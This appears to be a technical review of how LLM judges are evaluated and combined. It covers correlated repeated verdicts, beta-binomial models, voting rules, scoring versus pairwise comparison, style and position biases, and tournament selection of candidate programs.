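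### The effective number of votes

The variance formula gives a simple way to express how much a set of correlated verdicts is worth. The mean of m independent scores has variance s²/m. Setting this equal to s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Error correlation r | 5 votes | 10 votes | Ceiling, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
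| 0 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Real correlations tend to be in the lower half of this table. Zhang and Martinez measured correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated verdicts from one judge on their balanced test set. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine different models were worth about two independent votes.

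The r in this formula is the correlation between errors. To calculate it, Kohli marks each verdict as right or wrong and correlates the marks. Correlating the verdicts themselves would not measure shared error, because two perfect judges' verdicts would have a correlation of 1 even though the judges made no errors.

The formula also assumes that every pair of voters has about the same correlation, which is natural for repeated runs of one judge but less so for a mixed panel. Kohli checked this assumption by dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. When all the correlations equal r, that eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r, so the two methods agree exactly. For the nine models, the two methods gave 2.16 and 2.18. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that when voters have different error rates, the formula describes an average of errors rescaled to equal variance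 and no longer gives the variance of the plain average.

The effective number of votes measures the precision of an average, so even where the assumptions hold, a majority can become less accurate as that number rises. For a yes/no verdict, r is the variance of the judge's chance of being right across items, divided by p(1 − p). In the mixed case, r is 0.09/0.16, or about 0.56. Going from five votes to nine then raises the effective number from 1.5 to 1.6 but lowers the majority's accuracy from 81.1% to 80.4%.

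### The beta-binomial model

Predicting how often a majority is right requires a model of how the judge's chance of being right varies across items. The usual choice is the beta-binomial model. Each item has its own probability q that a verdict on it is right, and q varies across items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Given q, the verdicts on an item are independent, so they are correlated only because they share the same q.

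Two numbers fix the model: the average accuracy p and the correlation r. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, the beta distribution's parameters are

α = p(1 − r)/r and β = (1 − p)(1 − r)/r,

and the probability that exactly j of k verdicts are right is

P(j right) = C(k, j) × B(j + α, k − j + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the integral of t^(x − 1) × (1 − t)^(y − 1) from 0 to 1 for arguments x and y. Adding up the terms with j above k/2 gives the majority's accuracy. If k is even and a coin toss settles ties, half of the term for j = k/2 goes in as well.

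The model is close to Condorcet's when r is close to 0, because every item then has q close to p. When r is close to 1, nearly every q is close to 0 or 1, so the judge is almost always or almost never right on a given item, and further votes rarely change the majority verdict.

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.56, as in the mixed case, the beta-binomial model predicts that the majority of five votes will be right 81.5% of the time, close to the true 81.1%, whereas independence predicts 94.2%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a similar improvement on real verdicts. For juries made of repeated samples from one judge, the typical error in predicted accuracy fell from 7.8 percentage points under independence to 0.8 under the beta-binomial on one dataset, and from 9.3 to 0.4 on another. Since r was estimated from the same votes, these results show that the beta-binomial can fit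 the pattern of votes, but not that it can predict accuracy on new ones.

When p is above one half, a single beta-binomial always predicts that more votes help, because the beta distribution has more weight at any distance above one half than at the same distance below it. In the mixed case, it predicts that accuracy climbs slowly to about 82%, but the real figure peaks at three votes and returns to 80%. In *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a mixture of two beta-binomials, one for easy items and one for hard ones. They chose this after plotting how many of 11 verdicts were right on each item and finding peaks near 11 and near zero.

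Zhang and Martinez also use two beta-binomials, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. Their model estimates a judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates from the pattern of repeated verdicts, without any known labels, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. It generally needs at least five verdicts per item, because it must also estimate the correlation between an item's verdicts. They also fitted a version that assumed independence, and in all 42 settings they tried, its 95% interval for the false acceptance rate missed the true value.

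### Rules for combining verdicts

Majority voting treats false acceptance and false rejection alike, but other rules can reduce one at the expense of increasing the other. The strictest rule rejects an answer if any verdict rejects it. Suppose a judge has a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 5%, and gives five independent verdicts. Under this rule, the probability of accepting a wrong answer is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and the probability of rejecting a right answer is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

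The table compares this rule with others. Its last two columns apply the beta-binomial with r = 0.5 separately to right and wrong answers.

| Rule for five verdicts | False acceptance, r = 0 | False rejection, r = 0 | False acceptance, r = 0.5 | False rejection, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the first | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Reject if three or more reject (majority) | 16.3% | 0.12% | 28.1% | 4.1% |
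| Reject if two or more reject | 3.1% | 2.3% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Reject if any rejects | 0.24% | 22.6% | 10.6% | 11.0% |

With independent verdicts, requiring two rejections cuts both kinds of error. At a correlation of 0.5, it cuts false acceptance by about a third and slightly raises false rejection, while majority voting has almost no effect. The strict rule still cuts false acceptance by nearly two thirds, to 10.6%, compared with 0.24% when verdicts are independent.

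The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common wrong answers are. If 300 of 1,000 answers are right and verdicts are independent, the strict rule passes 232 right answers and about 2 wrong ones, while the majority rule passes 300 right answers and 114 wrong ones. The strict rule would suit someone who needs a few answers they can trust. It also saves calls, because the judge can stop at the first rejection.

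The strict rule, which rejects a proof if any reading objects, suits long proofs. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that a judge often misses the flaw in a flawed proof but seldom invents one in a sound proof. Suppose each reading finds the flaw 30% of the time. A majority of five independent readings would catch it only 16.3% of the time, less often than a single reading, while the strict rule would catch it 83.2% of the time. In their test on olympiad solutions, adding readings barely changed performance under majority voting but kept improving it under the strict rule.

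The strict rule also gives a judge that invents flaws more chances to do so. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected under a version of this rule, although the dataset's annotators had marked them correct. In 10, the model had found a critical error that the annotators had missed, while 4 of the rejections were nonsense. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tried a compromise that failed an output if it received at least four rejections. This caught 30.9% of invalid outputs, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and passed 95.5% of valid ones.

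Graded scores can be combined by taking their mean or their median. The mean is better when the errors are ordinary noise. With many independent scores and normally distributed errors, the median's variance is about 57% higher. The median is better when a few scores are wildly off. If a judge gives an answer 8, 8, 9 and 8 out of 10, and a program that can't read the fifth reply records it as 0, the mean drops to 6.6 and the median stays at 8. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found that such failures affected 0.6% of scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and 33% for the smallest judge on one set of multilingual prompts. The paper also considers the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging, but this requires guessing how many to drop. The median requires no such guess and works as long as bad scores are a minority. If most runs give a confident answer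 too high a score, the median will be too high as well.

### Keeping the average to break ties

When binary verdicts are coded as 0 and 1, their median is the majority vote and their mean is the share that accept the answer. With five verdicts, the mean can take six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), so it can separate answers that would tie on a single verdict.

The judge in the bookshop example gave the terse correct answer a p(yes) of 0.95 and the confident wrong one 0.70. Suppose it samples each verdict independently with those probabilities, and a coin toss settles ties.

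| What the judge's verdicts are turned into | The two answers tie | The right answer wins, after coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict each | 68% | 62.5% |
| Majority of five each | 84% | 58.1% |
| Average of five each | 21% | 84.8% |

When choosing between two answers, taking the majority of repeated verdicts works worse than using a single verdict, because both answers usually pass and the majority discards the difference between five acceptances and three. The average keeps that difference, so it is better for choosing between answers, while the majority is suited to deciding whether an answer passes.

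More verdicts bring each average closer to the underlying p(yes). When p(yes) is higher for the wrong answer, averaging therefore makes the grader more likely to choose it. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, the right answer would win 37.5% of the time with one verdict each and 15.2% with the average of five.

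## Experiments that change an answer's style but not its quality

Asking a judge for several verdicts doesn't remove its bias towards confident answers, but switching from scoring one answer to comparing two, or the reverse, might reduce it. Researchers have tested this by having the same judge use both formats on answers edited only in features that it should ignore.

### Distractors in answers of equal quality

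Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment of this kind in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using two sets of answers. One set covers 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a short program can check. For example, one prompt asks how to pay taxes and requires exactly three paragraphs, bullet points in one of them, and the words "calculate", "file" and "conclusion". For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then rewrote it in assertive, wordy and flattering styles. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed the rules, so its style shouldn't have mattered.

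The judges were four open-weight models from 2024, two small (Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B) and two larger (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B). To score a single answer, each judge graded it from 1 to 7, and the researchers took the probability-weighted mean of the grades. To compare two answers, each judge chose A, B or a tie with the answers shown in both orders, and the researchers combined the probabilities. Both prompts included an instruction not to let length influence the judgment.

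Scoring these equally good answers separately produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, while comparing them directly produced ties in 2% to 7%. The comparisons tended to favour the restyled answer. An assertive style swayed the larger judges most, while the small judges often favoured wordier answers.

The tie rates depend partly on how the researchers counted ties. Two weighted means should rarely be identical, since each can take almost any value between 1 and 7, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers rounded them. A comparison counted as a tie only if the final verdict was "tie". The more usual rule also counts a tie when the winner changes with the order of the texts, and it would have produced more ties. Under that rule, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that ties became more common as the two texts got closer in quality.

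Some newer judges also call ties more often, at least when the two answers are identical. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) had three judges compare an answer with itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called a tie 96% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B nearly always, but Nemotron 3 Nano did so only 42% of the time.

At least one edit also changed the answer's quality. A prompt printed in the paper forbids the words "yes" and "no", but the assertive version of its answer contains "no" twice, so a grader should not have given both versions the same score.

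The other set came from MT-Bench, whose questions are mostly open-ended. Each judge first chose between two answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. The judge then graded the pair again. For one math problem about bus passengers, the correct answer was 38 and the losing answer was 15. The assertive version reads, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

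The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% when the judge scored each answer separately. The gap appeared with every judge and every style. Rates ranged from 26% to 43% for comparisons and from 7% to 12% for separate scores.

A flip isn't necessarily an error. Tripathi and colleagues measured changes from the judge's first choice, which might have been wrong. On an open-ended question, tone can also be part of what makes an answer good. They had no control group of neutral rewrites, so some flips may only show that any change of wording can change the verdict between two closely matched answers.

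### When the more appealing answer is worse

In a harder test, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Without restyling, the two larger judges could usually identify the better answer, both when scoring and when comparing, especially if the other answer broke several rules. When the researchers made the worse answer assertive, accuracy in comparisons fell sharply, most of all when that answer broke only one or two rules. Accuracy in scoring stayed about the same.

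I find this better evidence for scoring than the tie rates are, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would also produce a tie every time.

The same paper tested whether more assertive answers could raise a model's place on a leaderboard. The researchers used Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, to rank the six models that had answered MT-Bench. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and ranked all six again. With Llama 3.3 70B comparing answers, those three models (GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) rose considerably. The ranking based on scores changed less, but it was not clearly more accurate, because it had initially placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, among the bottom three.

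Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested OpenAI models in both formats and checked their choices against human labels. Their adversarial set, from the LLMBar benchmark, has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better. In their example, the task is to find the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One answer is "4x + 5", which is right, and the other opens with "Sure!" and wrongly gives 2x + 5 in a full sentence.

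They also used two sets of ordinary answers: 1,131 human judgements from MT-Bench and 358 pairs from the chat part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: comparisons | MT-Bench: scores | MT-Bench: comparisons | RewardBench chat: scores | RewardBench chat: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
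| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% | 90% | 94% |

Scores did better on the adversarial pairs, but comparisons did better on both ordinary sets. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues used the written score, and its frequent ties put scores at a disadvantage. On RewardBench they used weighted means, which seldom tie, and comparisons still did better by 4 to 12 percentage points.

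So the better format depends on the judge and on how often the worse answer is also the more appealing one. On the adversarial pairs, the advantage of scoring was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 points, or six pairs out of 319, for GPT-4o. With a stronger judge, there might be no difference between the formats.

Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations in which the judges had chosen the worse answer, and 64 of them correctly described what was wrong with it. When GPT-4o was simply asked for an explanation before the comparison, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell from 86% to 83%.

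Their remedy, called PREPAIR, splits the work into separate calls:

1. The judge writes a critique of the first answer without seeing the second.
2. It writes a critique of the second without seeing the first.
3. It sees both answers and both critiques, and picks a winner.

This requires an extra call per answer, though a critique can be reused whenever the same answer appears in another pair. On the adversarial pairs, PREPAIR raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across six judges. (Without Llama 3.1 8B, whose starting accuracy is 49% in one of the paper's tables and 61% in another, the average gain is 9 points.) GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 36% to 54%, but GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered accuracy by about 3 points each for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini and hardly affected the other two judges.

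Most of the benefit seems to come from hiding the other answer. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a critique of each answer while it could see both, its accuracy was only 38%. This fits the explanation that a second answer draws the judge's attention to the most visible differences, such as tone or length.

Neither paper isolates correctness. Tripathi and colleagues recommend scores for judging it, but they left factuality and reasoning, among other criteria, for later work. Checking a formatting rule mostly requires careful reading, whereas checking a sum requires working it out. A judge that can't do the sum may rely on tone instead, whether it is scoring one answer or comparing two. The judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study also gave verdicts without reasoning first, so the 35% and 9% may not apply to models that solve the problem before grading it.

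### Coarse scores and small differences

A coarse scale could make a judge's scores look resistant to distractors even if the judge were as biased as when it compares two answers. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to any confidently worded answer and then rounds to a whole number. If the unrounded scores are spread evenly, the bonus changes the rounded score in 20% of cases. If the judge instead compares two answers that differ only in how confident they sound, and its judgments have no noise, the same bonus decides the result every time.

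Rounding hides real differences in the same way. If a correct answer deserves 0.2 points more than a wrong one, rounding to whole points gives them the same score in 80% of cases. If the judge prefers the wrong answer, rounding can produce a tie but can't put the correct answer ahead.

A change in sound can affect a speech judge's comparisons while leaving most or all of its scores unchanged. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models that rate the quality of speech by changing one feature of the sound at a time. When they raised the volume by 6 decibels, a judge called SQ-LLM, which scores from 1 to 5, gave every clip the same score as before, but it preferred the louder clip in 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half. When they added a second of silence at each end, another judge, UniSRM, gave 86% of clips the same score but preferred the padded clip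 in only 7% of comparisons.

Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse pattern. It scored the padded clips about half a point higher on a scale from 1 to 10, but its comparisons, many of which were ties, showed no preference. A coarse scoring scale can't explain this result, because it could only have kept the effect from showing up in the scores.

With text, the number of ties depends heavily on the scale. Gondara and colleagues had three judges grade about 15,000 answers in several formats. Two answers drawn at random tied 50% to 58% of the time with a binary verdict, 24% to 30% with a scale from 1 to 5, and 10% to 14% with a scale from 0 to 100. The 0 to 100 scale reduced ties less than its 101 values suggest, because the judges mostly used multiples of five.

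Many of these ties are between answers that differ in ways a judge could have found. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored pairs of answers from 1 to 5, one answer at a time. The answer that GPT-4 preferred got a higher score in only 50% of pairs. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare answers that it had scored equally but that his reference labels rated differently in quality. It picked the better one 79% of the time.

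Coarse scales don't explain all the evidence in favor of scoring. On the adversarial pairs, Jeong and colleagues used weighted means for the OpenAI judges, so rounding can't explain why those scores put the right answer ahead more often than direct comparisons did. Tripathi and colleagues' larger judges also kept detecting broken rules when the answer that broke them sounded confident. A distractor apparently affects these older judges less, relative to a real fault, when they score one answer at a time. How much less is unclear, because none of these experiments varied the distractor and the fineness of the scale together.

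### Contradictions between scores and comparisons

If the two formats weigh features differently, a judge will sometimes prefer the answer it scored lower. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and another chat benchmark. With scores from 1 to 5, the two formats conflicted in 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B.

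The paper defines conflicts broadly. They include cases where both answers score 4 but the comparison picks one, and cases where the scores differ but the comparison is a tie. Only some of the conflicts are outright reversals, and the paper doesn't report what share.

Coarse scores cause part of the problem. Wang, Song and colleagues asked for scores on a 100-point scale and took the weighted mean, which cut the conflict rate to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B and 23% for GPT-4o. The lower rate doesn't show which format was right when the two disagreed. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge with rewards for consistency between its scores and its comparisons. A judge could earn such rewards by giving scores that have the same biases as its comparisons.

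Many contradictions probably involve answers that are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10. It still picked winners when it compared the answers, but on many questions with a small gap in scores, the winner changed between runs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs responsible for most of a judge's inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for ranking, because the answers are so close in quality.

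Comparisons can also contradict one another. Tripathi and colleagues looked for cases in which a judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. They found them in 10.8% of samples for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B, using a dataset of chat answers called UltraFeedback. (These were different judges from those in the distractor tests.)

Wang, Song and colleagues counted sets of four answers with at least one violation. Each set contains four triples, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The rate was 7% for Llama 3.1 70B, 12% for GPT-4o and 32% for Llama 3.2 3B. They also counted ties that don't carry over, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C, and most of their violations involved ties.

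A judge that ties answer A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C, isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose the answers deserve scores of 4.4, 4.2 and 4.0, and the judge can detect only gaps of 0.3 or more. It will miss the two gaps of 0.2 and call those pairs ties, but correctly prefer A to C because they differ by 0.4.

Better handling of the two orders removes most violations. The baseline in *TrustJudge* declared a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. Adding each outcome's probabilities from both orders and choosing the most likely outcome cut GPT-4o's violation rate on sets of four from 12% to 3%. It also raised the share of comparisons that matched the human-checked label from 79% to 82%.

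A judge's preference between two answers can also depend on a third answer in the prompt. Tripathi and colleagues had the two Llama 3 judges rank three answers, then replaced one answer and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. It did in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 14% to 17% when it came first.

### Order effects and shared biases in single scores

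Grading one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the prompt often contains another list, the rubric's descriptions of what each score from 1 to 5 means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight judges grade each answer ten times, reordering this list so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no position bias would choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

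On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position in the list of scores 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%, while GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias. When the list runs from 1 to 5, as usual, favouring the last position makes a judge lenient and favouring the first makes it strict.

Cutting the scale to two options doesn't remove this bias. Gemma 3 27B's bias then corresponds to choosing its favoured position about 59% of the time. The order of "correct" and "incorrect" in a prompt may therefore matter, though Xu and colleagues tested rubrics for the quality of stories, summaries and chat answers, not verdicts on correctness.

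Some prompts have the model score several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency. Reordering the criteria significantly changed the scores in 58 of 60 tests, and moved the average score on a criterion by up to 0.8 points out of 5.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the score options made no difference, but averaging its scores over several orders improved agreement with human ratings. Xu and colleagues found that three different orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, whereas repeating one order ten times gave only 8%. The gain from averaging over different orders was clearest for judges with a strong position bias.

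Using ten orders instead of one also changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Not all of these changes were due to position bias, since GPT-OSS-120B barely favoured any position and its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Averaging may have separated answers that had been tied or nearly tied.

Position bias affects comparisons differently, because it favours one answer over the other. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and 25 points more often in the worst case. Comparisons were still more reliable than rubric scores in that study. Running each comparison in both orders corrects much of the bias, whereas a lenient rubric order raises every score and can go unnoticed.

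A model that scores answers one at a time can give the same answer different scores in different languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had models score the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Average scores differed by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian and French near the bottom. The gap was larger for Qwen3-32B, which reasoned before grading. Its average scores on safety questions differed by 1.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages.

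Within each language, the better answer usually still gets the higher score. The harm comes from using the same pass mark for every language. On safety questions, one reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although they had the same content.

In a comparison between two Ukrainian answers, this shared bonus would largely cancel.

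## Experiments in picking the correct answer from several

A model that tries a problem many times often gets it right at least once. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks. A judge can look for the successful attempt by scoring every attempt or by comparing them. Experiments on picking the correct attempt are the strongest evidence for comparing.

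### One right program and one wrong one

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built pairs of programs in which exactly one works. They took 1,055 problems from programming competitions, had strong models write several programs for each, and counted a program as right if it passed all of the problem's tests. They dropped problems where every program was right or every program was wrong, then drew one right and one wrong program at random for each remaining problem.

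To compare two programs, the judge wrote its own solution and then named the better program, with no ties allowed. It compared each pair in both orders, and the reported accuracy is the average of the two. To score programs, the judge graded each one separately from 1 to 5, and the program with the higher score won. The scores tied in 37% to 60% of pairs, depending on the judge, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that comparison works better than scoring for code.

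The paper's main results for the two formats cover different sets of pairs. The comparison results come from 2,103 pairs written by seven models, but the scoring percentages are consistent only with the 1,011 pairs written by three of them. Another experiment in the paper gives comparison results for each of those three models, so the table pools these to compare the formats on pairs from the same three models. It counts a tied score as half right.

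| Judge | Right program scored higher | Tied | Wrong program scored higher | Scores, half credit for ties | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-14B | 27% | 56% | 17% | 55% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39% | 52% | 10% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 47% | 8% | 69% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 49% | 11% | 64% | 75% |
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 47% | 7% | 69% | 76% |

Half credit is fair to both formats, because a comparison whose winner changes with the order of the answers is also right half the time. Comparisons still do 6 to 11 points better.

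When QwQ-32B gave the two programs different scores, the correct program got the higher score 86% of the time. Its comparisons were right on 76% of all pairs. If they were also right on 86% of the pairs with different scores, they were right on 64% of the tied pairs. So comparing probably does better than guessing when the scores are tied, but it is far from reliable.

A tie on one of these pairs is also a grading error, because one program works and the other doesn't, and any pass mark would give both the same verdict. QwQ-32B scored the right program higher in only 46% of pairs. Any single pass mark would misgrade at least one program in each of the other pairs, so it could grade at most 73% of the programs correctly. Jiang and colleagues argue that a scale is a poor fit for code because a program is either correct or not. I think this is a better argument for a yes/no verdict than for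 a comparison.

When judges compared two programs on this benchmark, swapping the order of the programs changed their accuracy by up to 14 points. A judge with a 14-point change must have changed its verdict on at least 14% of those pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second program. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the correct program first when judging new programs, but with it second when judging repairs to faulty ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order.

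Models also judge pairs more easily than larger sets. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged pairs of its own programs, it picked the right one 70% of the time. In a stricter test with five attempts per problem, a right program beat every wrong one only 42% of the time.

### A tournament among sixteen programs

With 16 candidates there are 120 pairs, too many to compare for every problem. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, spend a fixed number of comparisons on the pairs that are hardest to separate. In each comparison, the judge reads two answers and rates both from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie. The method has five steps:

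1. Pair the candidates at random, so that each one meets an opponent.
2. Weight each result by the gap between the two ratings, divided by 9, with a minimum weight of 0.1. A candidate's quality is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win.
3. Give every candidate that has met fewer than two opponents another one, choosing the available opponent closest to it in quality.
4. Sort the candidates by quality and pair near neighbours, preferring the closest pairs and, among equally close ones, pairs that haven't met. Update the qualities and repeat until the comparisons run out.
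5. Return the candidate with the highest quality.

The fourth step resembles a Swiss-system chess tournament, where players meet opponents with similar records. The weights make a clear win count for more than a narrow one. If a program beats one opponent 9 to 3 and loses to another 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9, and its quality is 6/7, or 0.86, compared with 0.5 without weights.

In the main experiments, the model that wrote the answers also judged them. For the pointwise baseline, it rated each answer alone on the same scale from 1 to 10, and the answer with the highest rating was chosen. Comparisons led to more correct final answers than this baseline on every benchmark in this table, which lists the gains.

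| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 66.1% to 73.3% | 39.4% to 46.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | +8.6 points | +4.3 points |
| HMMT 2025 (maths) | +10.0 points | +6.7 points |

The 10-point gain is on a contest of about 30 problems, so it amounts to three more right answers. The programming benchmarks are larger, with 165 problems in CodeContests and 279 in LiveCodeBench v5.

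The baseline rated each answer only once. The tournament used up to 48 comparisons for 16 answers, and each comparison produced two ratings, so an answer received up to six ratings on average. The experiment therefore changed both whether the judge rated answers alone or in pairs and how many times it rated each one.

Singh and colleagues also ran a test with equal numbers of calls, but it doesn't separate the effect of comparing programs from the effect of judging each one repeatedly. Each method had 64 calls. The tournament used them to generate 16 programs and make 48 comparisons, while the baseline used them to generate 32 programs and rate each once. Averaged over the programming benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 45% of problems with the tournament and 33% with the baseline. A more informative baseline would have used the 64 calls to generate 16 programs and average three ratings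 of each.

Averaging repeated ratings might have helped, because single ratings often tied for the highest score. On one problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rated 12 of its 16 programs 10 out of 10, although only four of the 16 were correct. Using these ratings, it chose a program that was too slow to pass, while the tournament found a correct one.

Ties may also explain some of the results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug, then judged them from the report and the code changes alone. Taking the first patch fixed 79 bugs, taking the highest-rated patch fixed 85, and the tournament fixed 100. In the five examples printed in the paper, the rankings from single ratings mostly follow the order in which Gemini wrote the patches. This would happen if many ratings tied and the software left tied patches in their original order. If so, taking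 the highest-rated patch often meant taking an early one.

Comparing patches helped in one example and misled in another. Two patches for a plotting library added the same check in the same place, but one had an indentation mistake, and the tournament chose the correctly indented one. For a bug in the web framework Django, the tournament chose an elaborate patch that changed two files and introduced new faults, while rating each patch separately led to a short patch that worked. Singh and colleagues think the longer patch looked more thorough beside the shorter one.

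The choice of pairs also affected accuracy. On LiveCodeBench v6, with 48 comparisons, the tournament got 76.3% of the 131 problems right, against 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems.

Kwok and colleagues report that a simpler tournament selects better than V1's with fewer comparisons. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours, so each candidate appears once in first position and once in second. The few with the best results become pivots, and every other candidate is then compared with each pivot. With 20 candidates and three pivots, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 190.

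*V1* also gives a theoretical argument against single scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons don't fix the zero point of the quality scale, and Singh and colleagues infer from this that absolute scores have no common scale. But the missing zero point is a limitation of comparisons. A judge that rates whether a program will pass its tests has a scale with a definite meaning, even if its ratings are inaccurate.

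Their own training method relies on such a scale. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to rate two programs at once, and rewarded each rating only if it was near the top of the scale for a correct program or near the bottom for an incorrect one. They trained a second copy under the same rule to rate one program at a time. On three programming benchmarks, the copy that rated pairs chose a correct program 6.5 to 7.3 points more often than the second copy. As before, the copy that rated pairs rated each program several times, while the second copy rated each program once.

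### Agreement between questions and within them

Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference labels across a whole dataset. Landesberg shows that this can badly overstate how well the judge picks answers. For example, a judge might give 90 to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one. If answers to the easy question are generally better, the correlation is high, but the judge can't choose between two answers to the same question.

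His main test used 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each question had four answers from similar Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The reference labels were scores for quality rather than correctness, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models grade correctness.

Across the whole dataset, GPT-5's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47. The correlation was 0.27 after subtracting each question's average from the scores and labels. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and its recovery was 21.0%.

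Under simple assumptions, recovery equals the correlation within questions. Let quality and score both follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation ρ among answers to the same question. An answer with score s then has an expected quality of ρ × s. The judge picks the highest of n scores, so

expected quality of the judge's pick = ρ × E[highest of n scores].

The best answer has an expected quality of E[highest of n qualities], which is the same number without the ρ, because scores and qualities have the same distribution. A random pick has an expected quality of zero, so recovery equals ρ. This predicts 27% for GPT-5, somewhat above the actual 21.0%. Landesberg attributes part of the shortfall to ties, which the model assumes don't occur. Rounding may also have lowered the ρ of 0.27.

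These figures depend heavily on the mix of candidates. When he added a deliberately bad answer to each question, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though GPT-5 was no better at telling the four similar answers apart.

He then compared formats in several ways:

| Judge and task | Size | Recovery from scores | Recovery from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, best of two | 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
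| GPT-5, best of four, with some pairs missing | 3,741 questions | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, best of four, all six pairs | 100 questions | 26.2% | 12.3% |
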